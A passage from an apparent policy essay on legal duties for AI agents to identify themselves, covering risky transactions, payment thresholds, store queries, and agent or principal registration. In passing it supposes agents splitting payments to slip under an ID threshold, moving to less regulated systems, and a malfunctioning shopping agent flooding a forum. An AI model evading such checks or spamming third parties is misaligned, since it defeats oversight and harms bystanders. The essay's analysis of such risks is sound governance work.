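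A duty to identify is easiest to justify for risky actions. Hadfield and colleagues give the examples of opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. In each case the possible harm is large, and the agent has to go through a business that can refuse it if it has no ID, so the rule doesn't depend on a hostile agent's honesty. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that if the rules for ordinary payments are too strict, agents may move to less regulated systems. Lawmakers would have to set thresholds carefully, since an agent that needs an ID for payments above $2,000 could make two payments of $1,900. The rule would also miss harm from many small acts, such as spam.

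For ordinary purchases, requiring agents to identify themselves when asked would address much of the hotel's problem. An agent would have to answer truthfully or end the deal. Silence would then be much more informative, because a law-abiding seller could no longer ignore the question. Under the EU guidelines, an AI is already expected to answer truthfully when a person asks what it is. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof that lets an online service ask for evidence of who authorised an agent. But asking takes almost no effort, and if every store asks every visitor for everything, agents will have to identify themselves nearly everywhere. The law could prevent this by letting a store ask only for what the deal requires, such as proof of payment and a responsible party in escrow.

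Even if agents have no duty to identify themselves, a hotel can refuse to buy from selling agents that stay anonymous, or pay only after delivery. Those precautions do little for a third party that never chose to deal with an agent, such as a forum that a malfunctioning shopping agent floods with messages.

Universal registration would help the forum, provided the agent's operator had obeyed the rule. China may come closest to it if the identity code becomes mandatory. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a platform that can give each humanoid robot an identity from manufacture to recycling. A lasting number suits a robot because it has one body and usually stays in use for years. A software agent may exist for less than a second, so registering each one would mostly fill the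 registry with entries nobody looks up. A universal rule for software would work better if it required principals to register and keep records of their own agents.
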